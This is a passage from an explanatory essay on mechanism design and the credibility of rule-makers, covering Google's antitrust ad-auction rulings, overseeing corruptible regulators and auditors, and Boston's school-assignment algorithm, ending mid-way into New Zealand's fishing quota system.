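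An auditor can check an auction without making the bids public. The designer can deposit a fixed copy of its pricing program before the auction and keep a record of every bid. The auditor can rerun the program on those bids and compare the prices. But the auditor also needs evidence that the records are complete and all the bids are real, and participants who don't trust the designer have to trust the auditor.

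### Google's auctions in court

Online advertisers and the websites that sell them space often have to trust whoever runs the auction. According to the newsletter that Akbarpour and Li cite, neither side sees all the data, so they could discover cheating only by comparing what they have. Two American courts have recently ruled against Google, which runs auctions for both search and website advertising, but both cases concerned monopoly power and bear on credibility only indirectly.

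In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had unlawfully monopolised online search and the text advertisements that appear with the results, a conclusion he repeated in *United States v. Google LLC* (Mehta, 2025). Google did this through exclusive contracts with browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *District Court Holds That Google Unlawfully Monopolizes Online Search* (2024).

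The Justice Department's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, a set of slides from the case, quotes the 2024 opinion's finding that Google had been "charging supracompetitive prices for general search text ads", meaning prices above what competition would allow. Mehta also found that the product had become worse for advertisers, who received less information in reports on which searches led to their ads and could no longer opt out of keyword matching, which shows ads for searches similar to the ones they chose.

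These findings do not establish that Google broke its own auction rules. Under American law, a high price is not an offence in itself, and a company may change its rules without breaking them. But less informative reports make any cheating harder to detect. If an advertiser suddenly has to pay more for each click, a rival may have raised its bid, or Google may have changed how it scores the quality of advertisements, and an advertiser with less data is less able to tell which.

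Judge Leonie Brinkema's ruling of April 2025 dealt more directly with auction rules. It concerned the technology that places advertisements on other companies' websites. Website owners, or publishers, use a program called an ad server to choose which advertisement to show, and exchanges collect bids from advertisers. Google owned both a leading ad server, DoubleClick for Publishers, and an exchange, AdX. Brinkema found that Google had unlawfully tied the two together. According to PPC Land's *Court rules Google monopolized digital ad tech markets*, this helped Google gain 91% of the market for publisher ad servers.

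Simpson Thacher's *District Court Rules Google Is a Monopolist in Ad Tech* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes three policies that the court also criticised:

- "First Look" allowed AdX bids to win before the ad server had seen bids from other exchanges, sometimes at a lower price than a rival would have paid.
- "Last Look" gave AdX what the court called a "unique opportunity" to adjust its bids after seeing the highest bid from a rival exchange.
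- "Unified Pricing" rules prevented publishers from setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for other exchanges.

The painting auction shows how much a last look can be worth. Suppose Ben sees Ada's bid before making his own in a first-price auction. He will match it or beat it by a cent whenever he values the painting at more than her bid. Ada's best response is still to bid half her value, but she will now win only a quarter of the time.

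| Average result | Both bids sealed | Ben sees Ada's bid |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | $33.33 | $25.00 |
| Ada | $16.67 | $8.33 |
| Ben | $16.67 | $29.17 |
| Total welfare | $66.67 | $62.50 |

Here the seller represents the publisher, who owns the advertising space, while Ada bids through a rival exchange and Ben bids through AdX. The publisher loses a quarter of its revenue. Real advertising auctions are more complicated, so these figures are not an estimate of anyone's losses, but they show why the owner of an exchange might want its customers to have a last look. An auctioneer who announces this rule in advance and follows it has not broken a promise. Credibility protects participants from a designer who departs from the rules, but not from rules that already favour the designer.

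Unified Pricing is easier to defend, since it holds every exchange to the same minimum price. But a publisher that expects the highest bids to come from AdX can earn more by setting a higher minimum there, as Myerson's seller did when he handicapped Ada. The rule stopped publishers from doing this, which protected AdX, and the company that wrote the rule owned AdX.

Google rejected both rulings and said it would appeal, according to the trade publication Digiday. In the search case, Mehta issued an opinion on remedies on 2 September 2025, and Google and the government filed competing drafts of the final judgment two weeks later. A draft judgment filed that month in the advertising case would require Google to abandon Unified Pricing and let its ad server accept bids collected by independent software.

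## Who oversees the designer

The judges who ruled against Google were protecting advertisers and publishers from a company that wrote its own auction rules. But a judge, a regulator or an auditor can also profit from breaking rules, so someone has to watch them too. The Roman poet Juvenal asked who will guard the guards. In his Nobel lecture, Hurwicz argued that the answer need not be an endless series of guards, each watching the last.

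### The true game

Hurwicz denies that an equilibrium enforces itself. Economists sometimes claim that it does, because no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. But this argument covers only the strategies that the rules allow, and people can also break the rules. He calls the game that includes every feasible move, legal or illegal, the **true game**.

Suppose Ada values the painting at $40 and Ben has bid $30 in a second-price auction. Her best legal bid is $40, which gains her $10. But if she pays the clerk $5 to discard Ben's bid, she pays nothing for the painting and gains $35, which is $25 more. With a one-in-five chance of getting caught, only a fine of more than $125 would deter her. Someone has to impose that fine, and if it is the clerk, Ada could bribe him again to waive it.

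Hurwicz considers a strict definition of successful enforcement, under which every illegal move is worse for a player than some legal one, whatever the others do. He doubts this is reasonable, since even a law-abiding person may see no point in obeying rules that everyone else breaks. Myerson (2009), in *Fundamental theory of institutions*, proposes a weaker test, by which rules are enforceable if each player does best to obey them when they expect everyone else to obey.

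By this test, the same people could sustain many different sets of rules. Myerson's example is the American constitution, which is ink on parchment in a museum. Anyone could write a rival constitution on a bigger piece of parchment, but they are deterred because other people would treat it as treason, expecting everyone else to do the same. Culture and tradition determine which rules win this support as much as anyone's incentives do.

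### Ways out of the regress

Hurwicz describes several arrangements that do not require an infinite supply of guards. The simplest, which he thinks matter least, are physical, such as spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit.

The people he calls **intervenors** are more important. Their ethics rule out corruption, and they have enough power or standing to discourage it in the officials below them. He thinks they may be rare, but that well-functioning societies try to choose judges and rulers from among them. In Dianat and Freer's experiment, three of the 48 sellers who could overcharge never did, which suggests that such people exist but that a society can't expect to find them by picking officials at random.

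Voters can serve as the final overseers. If inspectors and their supervisors are corrupt but the supervisors are elected, voters can remove the supervisors, which gives the next ones a reason to keep the inspectors honest. This works only if voters find out about the corruption and someone counts the votes fairly. It also has a free rider problem, as public goods do, because a voter who spends a week investigating an official does all the work but shares the benefit with everyone.

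Ambition can lead officials to act against corruption even when ethics doesn't. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and gave a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a share further up. Higher judicial officials, who were not elected, set up a sting operation that led to arrests. Hurwicz thinks self-interest was enough to explain the operation, because it advanced these officials' careers and protected them from blame.

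But ambition helps only if the next job depends on someone who wants the rules enforced. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, quote a former assistant secretary of defense on military officers who managed contracts and hoped to work in industry after they retired. Being too strict with contractors might have hurt their chances.

Hurwicz's examples prove that corruption is not inevitable, but they don't show how often any of these arrangements works. He also notes that some rules, such as Prohibition, cannot be enforced in a given society.

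### Guards in a circle

Hurwicz's last arrangement leaves no guard unwatched. Guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. He says this works if being watched makes people honest, which leaves open what happens when the guards conspire.

Suppose the treasure is 90 gold coins. If the three guards split it, each gets 30 and nobody remains to report them. They will refuse only if each expects to lose more than 30 coins, for example because all three would lose posts worth 40 coins each in future pay. In general, a circle with no outside check resists a conspiracy of all its members only if their posts are together worth more than everything they could steal. In this example, the owner promises 120 coins in pay to protect 90. That makes sense for something that keeps producing income, such as a tax system, but not for a chest of gold.

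The guards also need protection from each other. Myerson starts from a 1974 analysis by Gary Becker and George Stigler, which found that the reward an official would lose if caught must be at least the profit from abusing the office divided by the chance of discovery. If an official could make $10,000 from a corrupt decision and had a one-in-four chance of being caught, the post must be worth at least $40,000 to him. People will pay to get such a job, so an efficient government could charge for it and refund the money on retirement if no evidence of wrongdoing has appeared. But then the leader gains by convicting an honest official and selling the post again.

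Myerson's own model shows how hard it is to rule this out. A leader cannot see whether a provincial governor is corrupt, only whether crises occur, and corruption makes them more frequent. Suppose each crisis must reduce a governor's expected future rewards by 10 to discourage corruption, and a governor will rebel if those rewards fall below 50. If a governor with expected rewards of 60 has a crisis, the leader could cut them to 50, but then he could not punish the next crisis without provoking a rebellion. So he holds a trial, which reinstates her at 60 with a probability of five sixths and otherwise dismisses her with nothing. Her expected loss is 10, as required. But the leader would always rather dismiss her, because he can then sell her office.

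Someone therefore has to check that the trial was fair, and Myerson argues that only the other high officials can. They depend on the same leader for their rewards, and if he cheats one of them, the rest may stop trusting him and start abusing their power or rebelling. The officials have to judge the trial collectively, because if guards simply checked one another in a circle, a guard who checked another's checking would soon have to know about everyone. Myerson thinks this is why rulers throughout history have kept courts and councils where officials could watch how the ruler treated their colleagues.

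This council protects its members from the leader, but it doesn't stop them from exploiting the public, even if they trust each other completely. Myerson expects political institutions to rest on small factions held together by family, school or personal loyalty, and he relies on competition from rival factions to remove those whose members cannot work together.

### Why a corruptible overseer needs cruder rules

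A legislature that cannot stop a regulator from taking bribes can still make the regulator's decisions less worth buying. Laffont and Tirole showed how in a model of regulatory capture, which they published in a journal in 1991.

In the model, a legislature pays a firm to produce something essential, and an agency investigates the firm's costs. Suppose these costs are either $200 million or $250 million, with equal probability, and only the firm knows which. Its managers can reduce them, but each further million saved takes more effort. Saving *e* million dollars takes effort they value at *e*²/200 million dollars, so by the hundredth million the added effort is as great as the saving. The legislature reimburses the firm's final costs and pays the managers for their effort.

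If the legislature knew the firm's costs, it would ask for savings of $100 million whether those costs were high or low. If it doesn't know, a low-cost firm can pretend to have high costs. Suppose the contract for a high-cost firm requires savings of $90 million, which brings costs down to $160 million, and pays $40.5 million for the effort. A low-cost firm can reach $160 million by saving only $40 million, which takes effort worth $8 million, and its managers keep the other $32.5 million. To stop the firm from pretending, the legislature has to let the managers keep that much even when the firm reports its costs truthfully.

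Now suppose the agency has a three-in-four chance of finding proof of the firm's true costs. It cannot forge proof, but it can hide it. If it finds that costs are low, an honest report takes $32.5 million away from the firm, so the firm would pay to keep the proof hidden. Bribery is inefficient because it usually takes the form of favours and later jobs and carries legal risks. If each dollar's worth of benefit to the agency costs the firm $1.50, the firm can offer benefits worth up to $21.7 million. The legislature can match this with a reward for reporting low costs. It can also demand less from high-cost firms, which leaves a low-cost firm less to gain from a cover-up.

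The table gives the legislature's best contract for a high-cost firm when the agency reports finding nothing, assuming each dollar of public money costs taxpayers $1.25.

| In $ million | Savings required | Low-cost firm's gain if the legislature is uninformed | Agency's reward for proving low costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency cannot be bribed | 90 | 32.5 | 0 |
| The agency can be bribed | 70 | 22.5 | 15 |

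The second contract is closer to reimbursing whatever the firm spends. It wastes money whenever costs really are high and the agency finds no proof, but it makes keeping the agency honest less expensive. No bribe is paid under either contract, so an investigator would find no corruption, even though the threat of it has changed the rules. Laffont and Tirole compare the visible part of capture to the tip of an iceberg.

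They find a similar effect on prices. Suppose a firm serves two groups of customers, one cheaper to supply than the other, and the legislature doesn't know which. If it sets a lower price for the cheaper group, the other group has a reason to pay the firm to lie about which is cheaper. When the cost difference is small and only the more expensive group can organise, the best rule is to charge everyone the same price, although the cheaper group then subsidises the other.

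An interest group has influence in this model when it benefits from information being hidden. Consumers who want more output have no influence, because they benefit when the agency tells the truth. Local residents harmed by the firm's pollution do have influence, because a legislature that doesn't know a firm has high costs will order less output from it. To reduce the residents' stake, the legislature narrows the difference between what it orders when it knows the firm's costs are high and when it doesn't, which raises the profits of low-cost firms. Better-organised residents can therefore raise a polluter's profits, unless the legislature can tolerate shutting down a high-cost firm.

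Laffont and Tirole assume that the legislature wants to maximise welfare, which they admit is an oversimplification. Their model has the legislature oversee the designer, but it doesn't address who oversees the legislature.

### Auditors in Gujarat

A firm that chooses and pays its own auditor can influence the audit without offering a bribe. In the Indian state of Gujarat, polluting plants hired their own environmental auditors, who had reason to fear that an unwelcome report would lose them the next contract. An auditor chosen and paid by an AI company is in the same position.

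Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants, which they reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff later repeated the auditors' measurements at some plants, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports.

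Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed. In terms of the models above, the central pool removed the firm's power to reward a false report, and the repeat measurements raised the chance of discovery. The auditors' honesty still depended on the people who ran the pool and did the checking. These included researchers who wanted accurate data. A regulator running the system alone might care less about accuracy.

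### Paying a ruler not to steal

The person at the top who needs oversight may control the whole economy. In *Political Economy of Mechanisms*, Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski (2008) ask how well citizens can do when a selfish politician decides how to divide everything they produce. Each year, citizens choose how much to work, the politician divides the output between their consumption, investment and himself, and then they vote on whether to keep him. He can take all the output for himself, though he would then lose office.

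As with the guards in a circle, the reward has to match what the politician could steal, so he will hold back only if staying in power is worth at least as much to him as one year's total output. Suppose citizens produce $100 a year and he values a dollar next year as much as 90 cents now. A payment of $10 a year for as long as he governs is then worth $100 to him, which is just enough. If he values next year's dollar at only 80 cents, they have to let him take $20 a year.

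This also affects how much people should produce. In the example, every extra dollar of output raises the amount the politician could seize, so citizens must pay him another 10 cents a year. They gain only 90 cents from each extra dollar, as if their work were taxed at 10%, so they do best to work somewhat less than they otherwise would.

Acemoglu and colleagues found that citizens can do better by making the politician's rewards grow over time, at least in an economy without capital, because money promised for the tenth year discourages theft in every year before it. The loss of output eventually disappears if the politician is at least as patient as the citizens, but never does if he is less patient, as many people think politicians are. Citizens who judge each year by the same fixed standard cannot remove the loss in either case.

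In the best arrangement, citizens threaten to vote out the first politician but never do so, because someone who expects a long career has more to lose. The citizens in this model are all alike, see exactly what he takes and agree on when to remove him, so real voters are likely to do worse. Finding a better person would not be enough either. *Markets Versus Governments*, a companion paper by Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski (2006), reports that under some further assumptions the results also hold for a benevolent government that cannot commit to its future taxes.

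### Whether the public can follow the rules

Voters cannot oversee designers if they don't understand what the designers are doing. The economist Glen Weyl, who designs mechanisms, raised this complaint about his own field in *Why I Am Not A Technocrat* (2019). He uses "technocracy" for the view that experts trained in formal methods should make most policy while the public judges only the final results.

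His argument is partly about information. Every formal model leaves something out, and experts from a narrow social class tend to miss the same things. Ordinary people may know what is missing, but while the experts discuss their designs in papers and seminars, they let the public respond only through votes, bids or survey answers. If the public can judge only results, a disaster has to happen before anyone corrects the model. In auctions, for example, designers usually assume that bidders know what an item is worth to them and don't care who else wins, and standard designs can fail badly when these assumptions are false.

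Weyl's other concern is corruption. He thinks complicated auctions benefit experts who understand them and are friendly with the designers, because these experts can work as consultants to bidders and outsiders cannot tell what is wrong. He wants designers to value "legibility", even if it makes a design less efficient. A design is legible if people outside the field can understand, criticise and adapt it. A property website with posted prices is more legible than the spectrum auctions in which companies bid for combinations of licences.

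In *Contra Weyl On Technocracy* (Astral Codex Ten, 2021), the blogger Scott Alexander replies that formal rules are deliberately restrictive, to leave officials less room for bias. A short program that divides a state into compact electoral districts might slightly favour one party, but a party that draws the map by hand can favour itself far more. American colleges in the 1920s replaced admission by test scores with "holistic" judgement in order to admit fewer Jews. Anyone can inspect a formula, but not an admissions officer's intuition. He adds that consulting the public can fail too, and blames the San Francisco Bay Area's housing shortage on neighbours who object to every new building.

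Weyl answered in *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy* that he opposes a certain spirit of design and has nothing against mechanisms. He conceded that he had not looked closely enough at some of the people he criticised. But he thought Alexander treated one group's way of reasoning as uniquely unbiased and was unwilling to justify it in terms other people accept.

Alexander and Weyl disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Alexander's best examples are rules that a newspaper could print in a paragraph, and Weyl's main target is designs that only specialists can follow. Alexander's defence of formulas depends on people being able to check them, so it gives little support to an auction that few people understand. They still disagree about whether the public should only check a rule for bias or also help decide its purpose.

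In an essay for the online journal Nakamoto, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, calls a mechanism **credibly neutral** if people can easily see from its design that it does not favour or disfavour anyone. (He is describing the rules themselves, whereas Akbarpour and Li use "credible" to describe whether the designer will follow them.) He recommends that designers write no specific people or outcomes into a mechanism, let anyone verify how it runs, keep it simple and seldom change it. A designer who can adjust fifty settings can probably find a combination that benefits a friend, which is much harder with one or two. Laffont and Tirole's single price for all customers has a similar advantage, since nobody can gain by lying about which group costs more to serve.

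The test can still miss a designer's interest. Equal cost shares on the private road were simple and named nobody, but they benefited a designer who kept the VCG payments. The unequal shares that would have earned the designer nothing look like favouritism because they assign each person a different amount.

Buterin accepts that no mechanism is completely neutral and that a neutral one can still be terrible. He thinks a community should sometimes adopt a less neutral mechanism for a limited time if it has no other way to solve an important problem. His main example of a credibly neutral mechanism is private property. He values it for the problems it solves, although he says capitalism favours the wealthy. Property law can apply the same rules to every owner and still protect holdings that some owners or their ancestors took by force.

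## Why past injustice is a problem for mechanism design

Suppose A's grandfather took land by force from B's family, and A now holds it. The land is worth $60 to A and $100 to B. Now suppose instead that the grandfather had bought it at a fair price. A mechanism designer would describe the two situations identically, because the model contains only the agents, their types, the possible outcomes and the starting entitlements, and none of these differ. The designer would therefore make the same recommendation in both cases.

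Collective welfare is highest if B has the land. She could buy it from A for any price between $60 and $100, or a court could order him to give it back. The table shows what each would gain compared with the present.

| | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| B buys the land for $80 | +$20 | +$20 | +$40 |
| A returns the land | -$60 | +$100 | +$40 |

A sale and restitution are equally efficient, but the participation constraint favors the sale. A keeps the land if he stays out of the mechanism, so he can veto restitution. If the designer had recorded B as the owner, A would have to pay her at least $100 to keep land that is worth only $60 to him.

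A designer can drop the constraint. The VCG mechanism violated it by leaving Tom and Vera worse off, and governments violate it when they tax people who would rather not pay. But a designer who orders restitution because it raises total welfare still ignores the theft. The same reasoning would justify taking the land from A if his grandfather had bought it. If the land were worth $120 to A, this designer would have no reason to return it.

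Now suppose the taking left B's family poor, and she has only $50 in cash. A will not sell for less than $60, so they cannot agree on a price. An analyst who looks only at what people can pay would conclude that the land already belongs to the person who values it most. If B's family had kept the land, she would have refused any offer below $100 and A would have offered at most $60, so the analyst would have concluded that B valued it most. In both cases, whoever starts with the land keeps it, and the analysis seems to justify that outcome.

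The sale fails only if B cannot borrow the missing $10. But even with a loan, she would pay at least $60 for land her family never agreed to give up.

### Entitlements, wealth and preferences

Past injustice can affect a mechanism's results through people's starting entitlements, the wealth they can bid with, and their preferences. Returning land to those it was taken from directly addresses only the entitlement to that land.

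To see the effect of wealth separately, suppose the city auctions the plot next door, which nobody stole. A has $1,000 and bids $60. B has $50 and cannot match him, even if the plot would improve her life far more than his. A strategy-proof auction makes it safe for both to bid honestly, but it still gives the plot to A. Dworczak argues in *Inequality and Market Design* that mechanism designers still lack a comprehensive theory of how to take inequality into account.

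Poverty can also undo restitution. If B gets her family's land back but then needs money for an operation, she may have to sell it to A for $30. Both accept the sale, so it counts as an improvement for both. Li (2017), in *Ethics and Market Design*, quotes the philosopher Debra Satz, who thinks we should worry when a desperately poor person sells at such a price, even if the sale leaves that person better off.

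Past injustice can also change what people want. Suppose B grew up in a town where people like her did not own land, and she learned not to want it. She values the plot at $55 instead of $100. Total welfare is now higher if A keeps it, so the injustice has changed which outcome is efficient. A better auction would not help, because she really does value the plot at $55.

A designer should be slow to correct for this. Anyone who may replace B's stated value with the value she would have had in a fairer world can use the same power to ignore her, which would suit a designer with interests of their own. A modest value may also be a sensible response to present conditions. If parents rank a good school low because its staff treat children like theirs badly, their ranking is sound and the school needs to change. Still, economists do not always take preferences as given. Li notes that papers on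 online platforms tend to treat racial discrimination as regrettable, although a strict utilitarian would count the satisfaction of the people who discriminate.

### Whether A still owes B anything

So far the example has assumed that the theft still matters two generations later. The philosopher Robert Nozick defended this view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that people are entitled to what they acquired justly or received from someone who was entitled to it. When they got a holding in any other way, his *principle of rectification* requires us to estimate what would have happened without the injustice and to change holdings accordingly.

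This objection is awkward for anyone who defends A's veto on the grounds of property rights, because Nozick was a leading defender of free markets. A may refuse to sell only if the land is rightfully his. Nozick contrasted historical principles like his own with principles based only on how things are distributed now, and put welfare economics in the second group. He did not work out the details of rectification, but he suggested that, where history is unclear, making the worst-off group as well off as possible might serve as a rough substitute.

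The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron is the best-known critic of claims like B's. He has written mainly about land that European settlers took from indigenous peoples, especially the Maori in his native New Zealand. Turtle Talk's *Douglas Sanderson’s “Against Supercession”* (2011) reproduces an abstract that divides Waldron's case into three arguments.

One problem is that nobody can verify what would have happened without the injustice. B's grandparents might have sold the land in 1950 or gambled it away. This makes it hard to say how much A owes, but it doesn't follow that A owes nothing. Courts also have to guess what an injured child would have earned, and they still award compensation.

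Waldron also argues that entitlements fade. In his view, the best reason to respect property is that people build their lives around what they control. After two generations, A's family has made plans that depend on the land and B's family has made plans without it. But B's family did so because A's family kept them out. If claims fade for this reason, a thief gains by refusing to give anything back.

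Waldron's third argument is the **supersession thesis**, which holds that a change in circumstances can make a situation just even though it began in injustice. In *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, he imagines two groups, each with its own waterhole. One group starts using the other's waterhole without permission and without sharing its own. Then a disaster dries up every waterhole except the one they are both using. The intruders gain a right to use it, because they would otherwise have no water.

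It is hard to deny that this can happen. Patton, in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession*, agrees that it can, but finds that it happens only in limited circumstances, which colonisation in Australia may not have met. A's case, as described, does not meet them. Losing something worth $60 to him would be a real loss, but nobody would go thirsty.

Supersession may also leave part of the debt in place. In a later reply to his critics, Waldron says that supersession can be a matter of degree, and he distinguishes the return of property from compensation for the original wrong, which changed circumstances do not cancel. *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution* (Harrison 2021) similarly separates restitution from reparation. Suppose A may keep the land but has to pay B $30 for the wrong. She now has $80 in cash and can offer him $70 for the land, which she was too poor to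 do before, and he accepts.

Critics worry that the supersession thesis encourages people to take land and wait. Waldron replies that we should not pretend a true thesis is false because people might exploit it. That is a fair answer about moral truth, but a mechanism designer has to choose rules, and people can infer from a rule about old thefts what will happen after new ones. If the worst that can happen to A's family is a voluntary sale, they are sure to keep land worth $60 or get at least $60 for it. It is too late to deter A's grandfather, but that guarantee could encourage someone who is thinking of taking land today.

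Waldron's view does not support the standard model either. He thinks justice should be mainly about people living now and their circumstances. If A is rich and B is poor, justice may require A to give something up, whatever their grandparents did. An analyst who takes starting entitlements as given does not ask how A came to have the land, as Nozick would, or whether it is fair for A to keep it now, as Waldron would.

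### Hitzig's normative gap

Philosophers have a related dispute about how to study justice. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls worked out principles for a society in which people generally comply with just rules and conditions are favourable, an approach known as ideal theory. He largely left how to respond to existing injustice to non-ideal theory. Charles Mills objected in *"Ideal Theory" as Ideology* (2005) that philosophers who leave out conquest, slavery and segregation describe a society unlike any that exists, and that the omission suits people who benefited from those wrongs. Tommie Shelby has defended Rawls by arguing that we need an account of justice to know what counts as an injustice and what would correct it. Shelby has a point, since B's complaint depends on a principle that forbids taking land, but a description of a society without theft would not tell her what A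 owes.

Hitzig (2019), in *The normative gap*, brings this dispute to mechanism design. She argues that a mechanism can put an elaborate ideal theory of justice into practice, because the designer's formal criteria, such as efficiency and strategy-proofness, amount to an account of a fair institution. She draws on **performativity**, the idea from economic sociology that a theory can help create what it describes. Once officials adopt the mechanism, the institution comes to work as the theory says it should. Policymakers may have had other goals, such as racial integration, which the mechanism's objective then replaces. The **normative gap** is the distance between their goals and that objective.

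Hitzig adds that people may find it harder to criticise a policy on moral grounds, because a dispute about justice has turned into a technical problem that experts have solved. Her case study is the assignment of children to public schools in Boston.

### What Boston changed

In *Morgan v. Hennigan* (1974), a federal court found that Boston had deliberately segregated its schools. The judge ordered the city to bus children between neighbourhoods, and many white residents resisted, some violently. From 1989 the city let families rank schools and used a formula to assign places, subject to racial quotas. It dropped the quotas in 1999, the year after a federal appeals court ruled in *Wessmann v. Gittens* against racial preferences at the city's most selective school. By 2005 the city had used the formula without quotas to assign more than 75,000 students.

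Economists call this formula the **Boston mechanism**. Each school first fills its places from the children who ranked it first, in order of priority. Children gained priority by living nearby or having a sibling at the school. The mechanism then uses second choices to fill any remaining places. A child who just misses a popular first choice may therefore find their second choice already full.

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Pathak and Sönmez, 2008) describes the West Zone Parents Group, which had about 180 members and advised parents to put an undersubscribed school first, or to follow a popular first choice with a safe second one. Other parents did not know these strategies. Nearly 20% of students listed two oversubscribed schools as their top two choices, and 27% of those students got no place at any school on their list.

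In 2005 the city switched to **deferred acceptance**, an algorithm that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Each child applies to their first choice. Each school provisionally holds the applicants with the highest priority, up to its capacity, and rejects the others. Rejected children apply to their next choice, which compares them with the children it is already holding and again keeps those with the highest priority. When there are no more rejections, the provisional places become final. A child loses nothing by applying to a favourite school first, because places at the other schools are still provisional. The algorithm is strategy-proof for the children.

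This example is from Pathak and Sönmez, with names added. The schools Elm, Oak and Pine each have one place. Elm gives priority to Leo, then Ida, then Max, and Oak to Max, then Leo, then Ida. Ida's and Leo's parents understand the Boston mechanism, while Max's parents rank schools honestly.

| Child | True ranking | Boston mechanism | Deferred acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | Oak, Elm, Pine | Elm | Elm |
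| Leo | Oak, Pine, Elm | Oak | Pine |
| Max | Elm, Oak, Pine | Pine | Oak |

Under the Boston mechanism, Ida's parents expect her to lose Oak to Leo, so they rank Elm first, and she gets in ahead of Max. Leo takes Oak. Max has the highest priority there, but he ranked it second, and by then it is full. Under deferred acceptance, Oak rejects Ida in favour of Leo. She then displaces Max at Elm, Max displaces Leo at Oak, and Leo goes to Pine.

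Pathak and Sönmez proved that this pattern is general. In equilibrium under the Boston mechanism, honest families who do not rank a school first lose their priority there to every strategic family. In the equilibrium they like best, strategic families do at least as well as they would under deferred acceptance. When one more family becomes strategic, the other strategic families cannot gain and may lose. This may explain why the leader of the West Zone Parents Group asked the city to keep the old algorithm and help parents more to make informed choices. The school district wanted to replace the algorithm because a strategy-proof one "levels the playing field" for parents who do not strategise well.

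The benefit is less certain than this result suggests. Some honest families did better under the old rules, at the expense of other honest families. In *Playing on a Level Field*, Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020) also found that in large school systems where many children have the same priority, many honest families and many strategic ones can prefer either mechanism. Deferred acceptance spares parents from guessing how other families will rank schools, but it does not guarantee that the less informed get better places.

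### What the new algorithm left alone

Suppose Leo, not Max, has the highest priority at Oak because Leo lives across the street. Max's family lives further away because landlords and banks kept his grandparents out of that neighbourhood. Deferred acceptance now rejects Max at Elm and then Oak, and sends him to Pine. Ida gets Elm and Leo gets Oak, as under the Boston mechanism. Nobody has lied or could gain by lying, and no school has passed over a child with higher priority. Both of the algorithm's guarantees hold, but they are relative to the priorities it is given.

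In a school system, these priorities are the starting entitlements. Wealth also matters, even though nobody bids money for a place, because richer families can afford to live near the schools they want. Parents still rank schools by what they have learned to expect from them. The new algorithm did not change any of this or add places at good schools.

Hitzig's description of mechanism design as ideal theory is therefore right about starting positions but less accurate about behaviour. Rawls assumed that people would comply with just rules, whereas mechanism designers assume that people will lie whenever they gain by it. In deferred acceptance, for example, the designer plans for parents who would cheat if they could, but leaves out the city's past.

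Her claim that the theory reshapes the institution also holds, within limits. Boston installed an algorithm that makes its assignments satisfy a standard economists had defined. Philippe van Basshuysen's *Markets, market algorithms, and algorithmic bias* (2023) traces economists' broader shift from seeing markets as a spontaneous order to creating marketplaces for chosen purposes. But in Boston only the assignment rule came to match the theory, and the neighbourhoods stayed as they were.

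The claim that the mechanism displaced policymakers' goals needs more qualification. Boston gave up its racial quotas six years before it adopted deferred acceptance, so the new algorithm cannot have removed them. Officials in 2005 wanted to protect families who ranked schools honestly, and the algorithm did that. A city that uses it can still pursue integration by changing the priorities or reserving seats for particular groups. It is more accurate to say that adopting the algorithm addressed one question about fairness, and that people could easily mistake this for an answer to the larger question the court raised in 1974.

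The algorithm probably didn't take the politics out of school assignment either. Residents kept arguing about which schools families could choose from, and the city shelved a plan for new zones in 2009 and replaced its zones altogether in 2013. But an algorithm may make it harder for parents to object to the result, because they have to show what is wrong with a procedure that experts have certified as fair.

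### Designers who stay neutral

Li proposes **informed neutrality** as a way for designers to avoid the normative gap. In his view, designers should understand the main ethical theories well enough to define the standards each one uses, and then tell policymakers how every design performs on those standards. If a policymaker asks for a fair mechanism, the designer should ask what kind of fairness they mean. Designers should not try to settle which theory is correct. Li cites a survey of leading philosophy departments in which only 24% of respondents accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes maximising welfare.

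A designer who followed this advice in Boston would have reported how each algorithm affected integration as well as how it treated honest parents. Li's own examples of ethical questions include whether schools should favour children who live nearby if this entrenches economic inequality. Designers can also show policymakers that some goals conflict. No school assignment system can always respect every priority and guarantee that no child could do better without another doing worse, so nobody can be obliged to provide one that does both.

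But a designer can report only on standards that someone has defined. Li warns that designers without explicit standards fall back on familiar ones, such as revenue or total welfare. He proposes further work on standards such as privacy, liberty and protection from exploitation, but not on whether people acquired their starting entitlements justly. A designer could follow his advice carefully and still give B's family no way to state its claim.

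Neutrality also leaves the choice of goals to policymakers, who may have interests of their own. In 1974 the officials in charge of Boston's schools were the people who had segregated them. Li asks designers to be neutral only between reasonable ethical positions, which would rule out helping such officials keep the schools segregated. But the designer must then judge which of the client's goals are reasonable, and may be biased because the client is paying for the advice.

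## Ways to correct for past injustice within a mechanism

A government that accepts B's claim to her family's land still has to choose how to act on it. It can change what people own before the mechanism runs, reserve places for members of the group it wronged, or give some people's gains more weight than others' when it writes the rules.

### New Zealand's fishing quota

In 1986 New Zealand turned the right to catch fish into property. The government set a sustainable yearly catch for each species in each area and divided it into quotas, which owners could sell, lease or mortgage. In theory, trade then moves quotas to whoever can use them most profitably, regardless of who owned them first. The government gave the first quotas to existing operators, based on each operator's catches in its best two years from 1982 to 1984.

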